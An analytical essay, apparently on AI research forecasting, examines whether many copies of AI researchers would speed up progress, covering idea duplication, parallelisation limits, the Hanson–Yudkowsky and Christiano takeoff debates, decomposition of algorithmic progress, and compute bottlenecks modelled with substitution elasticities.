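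Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, and asked models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A laboratory would gain most by following the model only when its researchers were about to go wrong, but it would have to recognise those moments before it knew the outcome.

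## Would many copies of one AI have different ideas, and could they work at the same time?

A slight advantage in research taste would give an AI only a modest or temporary lead over the best people, so a large and lasting increase in the insight rate would have to come mostly from running many fast copies. A million copies might still find far fewer than a million times as many insights, because they may keep having the same ideas, or because each insight may build on the last, leaving most copies to wait for the current step to end. More varied copies would repeat each other less, but only faster copies would finish a long sequence of dependent steps sooner.

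### How much would copies repeat each other?

Suppose a field contains 1,000 undiscovered ideas, and each attempt by a copy lands on one of them at random, with all of them equally likely. An idea has a 0.999ⁿ chance of escaping n attempts, so the expected number of distinct ideas found is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

A hundred attempts produce about 95 different ideas, because few are repeats. A thousand produce about 632, and 10,000 produce nearly all the possible ideas. The last 9,000 attempts add only about 368 ideas, or one for every 24 attempts.

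Copies of one model probably wouldn't spread their attempts so evenly across ideas. The table also includes a case in which ten obvious ideas get 90% of the attempts and the other 990 split the remaining 10%.

| Attempts | Distinct ideas, all equally likely | Distinct ideas, ten favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 640 |

When some ideas are more likely to come up than others, it takes about ten times as many attempts to find the same number of ideas. A real model may also have ideas it is so unlikely to produce that no affordable number of copies would find them.

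People also duplicate each other's work, as Einstein and Smoluchowski did with Brownian motion. The human rate of insight already includes this duplication, so the comparison depends on whether copies of one AI overlap more than people do.

Early measurements suggested that copies of one AI have many of the same ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. They gave it a list of the titles it had already used and told it to avoid them, but only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct. Random draws from a pool of little more than 200 ideas would give about the same result, so another 4,000 attempts would have added very little. The exact number depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as one, and the model is now old.

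Using several companies' models may add less variety than one would hope. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Metaphors aren't research ideas, but the result is a reason not to assume that a different developer's model will think differently.

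Better prompts recover some of the variety. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), asked models for several answers at once, each with a probability, instead of one at a time. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity. If research ideas gained as much, Si's 200 distinct ideas might become 400, but nine tenths of the attempts would still be repeats.

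All three studies gave a model the same request repeatedly. A sensible laboratory would instead give its copies different problems, papers and experimental results, and the copies would become less alike as they worked. Tests in which agents do whole research projects are therefore more informative, but few exist.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the broadest such test so far, a twelve-week study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. People in 35 laboratories gave topics, hardware and budgets to 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies and shared them on a common server. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The largest group of studies was about continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without losing what it already knows. Of the 125 agent studies on this topic, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or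 problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers.

That gap is smaller than it looks, because the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences and the agents' studies had not. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, AI judges rated the agents' work only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale.

The study also found signs of repetition, which is different from a shortage of new concepts. Maier reports that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots when they reviewed each other's work. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring.

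Shared blind spots matter because making many attempts at one problem helps mainly when they might fail for different reasons. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models when it pays to run competing projects, and favours doing so in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the technical advance sought is large. If 20 approaches each have an independent 10% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, but if 20 copies all choose the same approach, the chance stays at 10%.

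The economist Phil Trammell considers the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred copies could have been slower to work out quantum mechanics than a single Einstein paired with Niels Bohr. The two men argued for decades about what the theory meant.

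Trammell doesn't expect this to last. Neural networks are far easier to reshape than brains, so he thinks that further training, and letting each copy keep learning from its own work, should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. This is probably possible, but the more varied team may search more widely and have worse judgement on average. A copy trained to favour ideas the others reject will often be wrong, since the others usually have good reasons to reject them.

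### Must insights come in order?

Even copies with completely different ideas might have to wait for one another if research steps depend on each other. Suppose one person needs 12 months to reach an insight, spending 11 on a search that many researchers can share and one on steps that must be done in order. Suppose too that each insight builds on the one before, so nobody can start the next one early.

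A thousand copies working at human speed get through the search in about eight hours, but they still need a month for the rest. That makes 1.011 months per insight, or about 12 times the person's rate. If each copy is also 30 times as fast, an insight takes about a day, and the rate is about 356 times the person's. For n copies that each think s times as fast as a person, the general formula is:

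multiple = s × 12 / (11/n + 1)

However large n becomes, the multiple can't exceed 12s. A hundred copies at human speed already reach 10.8, so going from a hundred copies to a million adds only about a tenth. Doubling the speed always doubles the result. (This holds only if the month of dependent steps consists of thinking, not of waiting for training runs.)

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computers with many processors. It seems to hold for AI agents too. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) used the theory of networked computers to predict how teams of language models would perform. It found that the gains from adding models follow the classical laws, and that the structure of the task limits those gains.

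The result in the example depends mostly on the assumption that each insight needs the last one. If a field instead had 1,000 unrelated insights to find, each of 1,000 copies could pursue its own, and together they would find them at 1,000 times one person's rate. Most research probably lies between these extremes. Suppose there are 50 lines of work, each with its own sequence of insights, and 20 copies on each. Each line then moves 7.7 times as fast as it would with one person, and the copies together find insights at 387 times one person's rate. But if 50 people were already at work, one on each line, the copies are only 7.7 times as fast as the existing workforce.

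The number of separate lines in AI research therefore matters as much as the number of copies. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making can require steps that can't be done efficiently in parallel, because each needs the output of the one before. Their argument uses complexity theory, which deals with how much computation a problem takes, and doesn't show how many steps in a research field must be done one after another.

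Trammell suggests estimating that depth from the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If most of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers could probably have found them only in sequence, and having more researchers would not have saved much time.

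### Is there a ceiling on useful researchers?

Growth models usually represent all of this with one number, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when research labour grows. In the standard model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.75, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, whether the number goes from 100 to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. Economists estimate λ from historical data, in which no research workforce grew a millionfold.

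Over such a range, the assumption that λ stays constant matters a great deal. With λ at 0.75, ten million times as many researchers would make progress about 180,000 times as fast, if ideas got no harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an alternative it credits to Trammell, in which a fast-growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, so each further task is harder to divide. Ten million times as many researchers then raise economy-wide productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about a 13-fold increase.

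Trammell has since gone further in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). He objects that the usual models let technology advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. His example is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join, with today's tools, they won't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once, but somebody has to build it first.

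He therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which is whatever allows people or machines to divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. Software that lets many AI agents work on one project as a team is an example. Whichever input is scarcer sets the limit:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs available, research inputs that parallelisation technology can put to use)

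Better technology can raise the ceiling, but at any given time, adding researchers beyond a certain number doesn't help.

An invented example shows what this does to recursive improvement. Suppose AI algorithms become four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Suppose also that ideas have become harder to find, so that keeping up the old percentage growth rate takes twice as much effective research. If the ceiling was already close, what happens next depends on how far it has risen, and Trammell's three cases follow:

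- The laboratory can put at least four times as many researchers to use. Effective research quadruples, and progress accelerates just as the usual models predict.
- It can put three times as many to use. Effective research still grows by more than the doubling that steady growth needs, so there is an explosion, but a slower one.
- It can put only twice as many to use. Growth stays steady. Automation may have raised the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't go on rising.

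If the ceiling rose less than twofold, growth would slow down.

This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion. Some forecasters observe that algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs used to improve them, and infer that automated research would accelerate itself. In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires this faster improvement, but it is no longer enough. The historical record also can't supply the missing number. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than an inability to use them, and if so, the ceiling hardly mattered in the period the data cover.

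However many chips a company has, it can't run every possible experiment at once, so somebody has to choose which ones to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable values could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, too many to store, let alone test.

He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and he doesn't estimate where the ceiling is or how fast it would rise. He has shown that forecasters left out a number that might matter a great deal, but he hasn't shown that the number is low.

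### Do larger teams of agents get further?

AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, which is the best reply to Trammell's worry. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can immediately read their code, results and experiment logs, whereas a new human colleague needs years of education and then months to learn how a laboratory works. Trammell accepts this, and expects the move from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But he argues that there would still be a limit, and that a population growing fast enough would eventually reach it.

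Small experiments support the first half of that exchange. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory but no assigned roles, and tested them on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Three agents that could communicate did as well as 13 working separately, and five did as well as 33. Each communicating agent therefore matched 4.3 independent ones in the smaller team and 6.6 in the larger. Success rates were low, at about 8% for the team of five, but teams could reliably solve a task that no single agent solved.

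The advantage also held on problems closer to research. One task was to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it accurate. A team of four agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution.

Park and colleagues found that independent agents can do better than agents that communicate when computing power is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Much research has no such measure, at least early on, when nobody yet knows which result to aim for. The lack of one may partly explain why agents in the 936-agent study crowded around an early leader. Sharing a breakthrough saves the other agents from having to find it themselves, but if a score only looks like a breakthrough, sharing it sends them all in the wrong direction.

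How people organise the agents also makes a large difference. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) observed that agents tend to get stuck in one line of reasoning, which the paper calls an idea basin. Their phased system first explores alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer. On 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions, independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57% and the phased system solved 78%, all with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. That is an improvement in what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, and it came from decades-old research on managing people. But 23 problems is a small sample, and the gain from borrowing well-known ideas may be hard to repeat.

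Adding whole laboratories has helped less. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI laboratories that shared their papers raised a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 70.2% to 79.8%, while a single laboratory raised it to 78.2%. The three laboratories were faster, but they cost $280 instead of $92 and sometimes ran similar experiments without knowing it. The extra gain may have been small partly because each further point of accuracy is probably harder to achieve than the last.

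Beyond some size, coordination could make a team slower. Neil Gunther, an analyst of computer performance, extended Amdahl's law by adding a cost for every pair of workers that have to keep in step:

speed-up = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + c·n(n − 1))

Here a is the share of the work that can't be divided, and c is the overhead for each pair of copies. If a is one twelfth, as in the example of the 12-month insight, and c is one millionth, a thousand copies are nearly 12 times as fast as one. A hundred thousand are only about five times as fast, and a million are slower than one.

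A hierarchy would let a million researchers work together without each having to coordinate with all the others, and it suits current agents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. But the number of agents that can do useful work in a hierarchy depends on how well the top agent divides the problem, and for a new kind of problem that may be the hardest part.

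On at least some problems, thousands of copies can work at once without merely repeating one another's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens. At half a million tokens per researcher-day, that is 260,000 days of work, or roughly a thousand working years, done in less than four days.

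Without matching runs by a hundred or a thousand agents, we can't tell how much using all 10,000 agents contributed. A month earlier, a Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, up from about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model began with more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, which is only 62 researcher-days by the same conversion. The problems were different, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of scale, but the zeta function result shows that a major result doesn't always take thousands of agents. Mathematics also suits large teams better than AI research does, because a computer can check a proof without training a model.

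Even when a team of agents keeps improving, it is hard to tell whether teamwork is the reason. In *GitSwarm* (2026), agents did research for hours at a time and built on each other's work through a shared repository. Some of their results improved steadily, but the paper notes that this doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from access to earlier agents' discoveries. Finding out would require tracing which experiments informed which decisions.

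Trammell proposes an experiment to measure directly how the number of agents affects progress. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and see how much progress each population makes in a fixed time. Because every population starts from the same point, the comparison would separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. The researchers would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes, because in his model an explosion depends on how fast this limit rises as well as on where it starts.

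## Does AI advance through a few large insights or many small ones?

A higher insight rate is worth much less if a few large insights produce most of the progress, because a laboratory could then find hundreds of small ones a week and still lack the large one it needs. Writers on AI call such uneven progress lumpy or chunky, and since 2008 they have argued about whether AI is lumpier than other technologies.

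### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how AI would advance on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in a live debate at Jane Street Capital in 2011. Hanson, an economist, expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had, through many inventions in many places, with no single moment of arrival. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to improve so fast that it would far surpass everything else within weeks or hours.

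In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described three ways steady effort can have abrupt results. In a cascade, one improvement leads to another, as farming led to trade, trade to debt records and debt records to writing. In a cycle, a step leads to more of the same step. Each fission in the first nuclear reactor caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A new idea that cuts the cost of training by a few per cent falls well short of this standard. Yudkowsky thought that programmers with such insights into intelligence might gain a sudden lead over rivals without them.

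His favourite evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and people. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the following week, he noted that the two species share about 95% of their DNA. Since people can do so much more, he thought there might be a threshold at which one last component makes a general intelligence far more powerful, though he said the evidence for this was only slight.

Hanson relied on research about innovation in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional larger one, so AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He accepted that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were exceptions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that one large earthquake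 shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two large gains in a row would have impressed him more.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning advances in unusually large lumps. In most fields, citations are distributed across papers in nearly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He reasoned that if machine learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they weren't. But this could show at most that machine learning resembles other fields, where citations are already very unequal. Hanson also recognized that citations might depend only on a paper's rank, so that the best paper of the year gets the same number whether it is slightly or vastly better than the next. Every field would then show the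 same pattern however lumpy its real progress, though he thought this unlikely.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to move beyond comparing examples by asking how much an AI would gain from using its abilities to improve itself. He described a "fizzle" in which each gain soon stops producing more, a "combustion" in which growth continues at roughly the pace of an economy, and an explosion. He attributed the combustion view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed this. In support of an explosion, he argued that evolution had not needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If so, better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. This is some evidence that work on improving intelligence produces large gains, but it doesn't favour large insights over small ones, because evolution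 accumulates genetic changes and has no insights in the human sense.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks the incidental predictions both men made in their debate and gives Hanson a slight advantage, though it allows that other readers could see anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. It also leans towards Hanson's view that AI advances through many small insights, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to a hundred or so little things. Some commenters disagreed because they thought that most of the difference between the two models came from more computing power, and that the Transformer, the design behind both, was a single simple idea.

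*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson was right about the importance of computing power and Yudkowsky was quite wrong. Yudkowsky thought the right algorithm would matter far more than hardware, but deep learning took off in the 2010s largely because researchers ran fairly old methods on much more hardware. This fits neither the theory that AI advances through a few brilliant ideas nor the theory that it advances through many modest ones. However, Hanson also had high hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, and today's leading systems did not learn what they know that way.

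### Do crowded fields advance smoothly?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI progress is likely to be gradual. For most inventions, he reasoned, a slightly worse version is easier to make and almost as useful, so if many people are competing to build something, one of them will build the worse version first. Abrupt jumps happen mainly in neglected fields, where a single well-funded team can make several improvements before anyone else has made one. Go was such a field until DeepMind arrived. Christiano expected advanced AI to come instead from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars and left no easy improvement unmade.

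Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which now takes about 25 years to double. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the later debate between the two men, reports that Christiano still gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance. More generally, Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement.

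Yudkowsky replied that having 95% of the ideas behind an invention often produces far less than 95% of the effect. Nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no one before the Wright brothers flew 80% as well as they did. He thought the first transformative AI would come from someone discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, just as the first aeroplane had come from discovering how to fly.

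Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes early and exploit them one at a time. Alexander thought this was a good reason not to give the example much weight. He also complained that both men kept playing "reference class tennis", trading historical comparisons such as the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. Neither could win this way, because there is always another comparison to offer.

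I find part of the disagreement easier to resolve than either man's examples suggest, because they measured different things.

Even when an idea arrives suddenly, performance can rise gradually as people spend time and money making the idea work. Christiano noted that a better method usually starts out worse than the one it replaces and overtakes it later, as cars did with horses. One critic replied that the gradual change would have done little to help people who had invested in horses. Both points can hold for AI, since a single idea might eventually account for most of the progress without ever causing a visible jump.

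### How large were past advances?

Studies of other industries support both sides. In 2000 the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff found that, across eight sets of data on inventions and innovations, the most valuable tenth earned 48% to 93% of the total returns. But when Samuel Hollander studied DuPont's rayon factories in the 1960s, he found that minor technical changes accounted for most of the fall in costs. Data on patents and products leave out many of the small adjustments that Hollander counted, which may be why the results differ.

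Researchers can measure the size of an advance in language models by how much computation it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. That trend doesn't show whether the savings came from a few large insights or many small ones.

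Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to perform equally well. They found that most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading earlier design, at a range of sizes, and extrapolated the difference in efficiency to the scale of training runs in 2023.

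| Change | Computation saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply, so a tenfold saving counts as half of a hundredfold one. The change in balance came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase data as fast as network size. Earlier advice from OpenAI had favoured larger networks and relatively less data, partly because it was based on small models. This large gain therefore came partly from correcting a mistake.

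These results look much lumpier than Christiano's guess of 10%, though he was thinking of sudden jumps in performance and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each idea was eventually worth. The results are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable values, which makes the extrapolation to 2023 very long. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the key difference between the designs by 25% either way.

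The table also omits better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times the table's total. But even if small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large changes would account for about 72% of the estimated gain, and the Transformer alone for 59%.

The Transformer's share of progress is smaller in other estimates. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold saving to it, which is about 41% of a 22,000-fold saving on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI attributed to it 23% of the improvement since its publication in 2017. The Transformer may also count as more than one insight. Attention, its core mechanism, already existed, and its inventors showed that a language model could rely on attention without the step-by-step memory of earlier designs. If attention and its use without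 that memory are counted as separate insights, AI progress looks less dependent on a few large insights.

Hanson's remark about earthquakes applies here too. The Transformer was the only advance of its size between 2012 and 2023, and one example is too few to estimate how often such advances occur.

The experiments also show that small insights can yield less in combination than their separate gains suggest. If the savings from all the tested changes had multiplied, the modern Transformer would have needed 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM at small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. Some improvements evidently solve the same problem, so a second one adds less once the first is in place. A company that multiplied the separately measured gains from thousands of AI-generated ideas could greatly overestimate its progress.

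### How computing power makes an idea larger

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the scale of training. In the small experiments, it reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. The extrapolation gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352 at the scale of 2023. The advantage grew without any improvement to the idea, because developers of notable models were increasing their computing power about fourfold each year.

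The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer design every year with more computing power each time, and the design includes one later refinement that halves the computation it needs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, it would stay twice as efficient, with no improvement from year to year. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who sees only the 63% could mistake the effect of growing computing power for a steady supply of new ideas.

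At the scale of small experiments, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone assume that researchers keep finding new ideas while hardware stays fixed, so they should not extrapolate from a period when much of the gain came from growing hardware. But an AI researcher that found a successor to the Transformer today could use it at the scale today's hardware already allows, without waiting years to get its full value.

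Computing power can also decide when an insight becomes possible. *takes on takeoff* describes "overdetermined" breakthroughs, techniques that cannot work in small systems but start working once systems are large enough. Many people would have tried such a technique anyway, so whoever succeeds may owe their success more to timing than to brilliance. It is very hard to predict which of the many ideas that fail today will work with a hundred times the computing power. An AI that thinks faster than people could list these ideas sooner, but without the hardware it couldn't confirm any sooner which ones work.

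### What chunkiness would change

In an online exchange, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel predicted that AI research would advance through a few large insights, though he added that nobody really knows. He expects that reaching a nearly optimal design for general intelligence will take only a few more innovations, perhaps only a single big one, followed by minor improvements with diminishing returns. He also attributes recent progress to one big idea, training on as many chips and as much undifferentiated data as possible.

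Vladimir Nesov, who was arguing that AI would greatly accelerate research, replied that building an AI that can do research by itself may take different innovations from building superintelligence. Developers might be able to build such AI researchers just by making existing systems larger. These would think perhaps a hundred times as fast as people and would soon find any remaining large insights. Even if there were none, Nesov expects the AI researchers to reach superintelligence by speeding up the construction of hardware.

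Nesov is right that needing a few large insights doesn't by itself make progress slow. Suppose human researchers would take ten years on average to reach some goal, and AI researchers progress ten times as fast. The average wait is then one year whether the goal requires one insight or a hundred, but the actual wait is likely to differ more from the average if it requires only one.

If an advance requires one insight that takes a year to find on average, and researchers have the same chance of finding it every day, the wait follows an exponential distribution. If the advance requires n insights found in order, each taking 1/n years on average, the average total wait is still one year, but the standard deviation is 1/√n years.

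| Insights needed | Standard deviation | Chance of under six months | Chance of over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 39% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.3 years | 3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 years | almost none | almost none |

Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence is between zero and two breakthroughs the size of the Transformer away, which would mean that the world is in the first two rows or needs no more insights. If one insight remained, researchers could not tell from past progress how near it was. After six months of searching without finding it, they would still have a year to wait on average. If they had started with a hundred to find, they would have found about 50 by then and could predict fairly well when the rest would come.

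Whether progress takes a few large insights or many small ones also affects how far one project could get ahead of another. Suppose two equally good projects work separately, and each would take a year on average to finish. If they need one insight, the winner finds it after six months on average, and the loser needs another year. If they need a hundred small ones, the average gap is about six weeks. The winner is also harder to predict when only one insight is needed. A project that works twice as fast as its rival would find a single insight first only two times out of three, but would almost certainly be first to find a hundred. The one-year lead assumes that the winner can keep its insight secret, and one simple idea is easier to leak than a hundred.

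Recursive improvement needs more than one insight. If only one is needed, a tenfold speed-up cuts the average wait from ten years to one, but no further insights remain for the AI researchers to find faster. If a hundred are needed, each can make the AI researchers better at finding the next. Gietelink Oldenziel's prediction is therefore compatible with a sudden jump in ability, but hard to reconcile with the long chain of successors that Good imagined.

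The calculation assumes that AI researchers have the same advantage over humans in finding large insights as in finding small ones. If the same process produces both, and large insights are rarer, ten times as many attempts should produce large insights ten times as often. The evidence so far is mixed. None of the AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and Karpathy's agent found real but not groundbreaking improvements. But in mathematics, AI has produced major results such as the Navier–Stokes proof.

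Suppose humans would spend five of the ten years on one large insight and the other five on many small ones. If AI researchers are ten times as fast at the small ones but no faster at the large one, the average wait falls from ten years to five and a half, so progress is less than twice as fast.

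## How much does faster thinking speed up research that depends on experiments?

Even if AI researchers find large insights as quickly as small ones, they still have to test them, and faster thinking doesn't add chips or speed up a training run. A higher insight rate therefore raises the progress multiplier only as far as experiments can keep up.

Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a week of thinking and then a week-long experiment whose result determines the next step. The project takes 20 weeks. Researchers who think ten times as fast finish in 11 weeks, and researchers who think infinitely fast still need ten. This is Amdahl's law again, with experiments as the part that doesn't speed up. If they take up a share w of the time and thinking becomes s times as fast, research becomes

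1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. However large s is, the result stays below 1/w. If half the time goes to waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. If a tenth does, the limit is ten.

People already avoid idle time by working on several projects at once. AI researchers could do the same, but their projects would compete for the same chips. A company can run short of experiment compute even if every experiment takes only an hour, and most of the debate is about this shortage.

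### A formula for thinking and compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If today's pace of algorithmic progress counts as 1, then:

pace = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is experiment compute and L is the amount of thinking, both relative to today. The weight a measures how much compute matters now. With equal weights (a = 0.5), 1% more of either input raises the pace of research by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily thinking can replace compute. When σ is near zero, more of one input barely helps without more of the other. When σ is 1 or above, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of compute.

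If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed a^(−σ/(1−σ)). The table gives the pace for equal weights and fixed compute.

| Amount of thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 5/6 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.3× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 3.3× | 6.0× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 3.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1,000,000× | 2.0× | 4.0× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 4× | 32× | no limit |

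At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same results as the example in which half the time goes to waiting. The results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 differ by less than a factor of two with ten times as much thinking, but by a factor of 16 with a thousand times as much. A company that replaced thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would have about a thousand times as much thinking. At that scale, the results for σ = 5/6 and σ = 1 already differ by a factor of three, although Davidson thinks these two values give similar results in the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

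The speedup also depends on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate a from spending, on the theory that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to its contribution. They guess that compute takes about two thirds of research spending. With that weight, the three ceilings fall from 2, 4 and 32 to 1.5, 2.3 and 7.6. Even at σ = 1, a thousand times as much thinking would make progress only ten times as fast.

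Nobody had estimated σ for AI research when the argument began, so sceptics used an estimate from manufacturing. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at about 0.7. Applied to AI research, that implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. According to Forethought, estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times. Those studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, so they are poor evidence for what happens when it grows a millionfold.

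### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on the fact that compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily use compute in place of researchers, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If it can't, it should keep the ratio about the same. A company that minimises its costs will choose:

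ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

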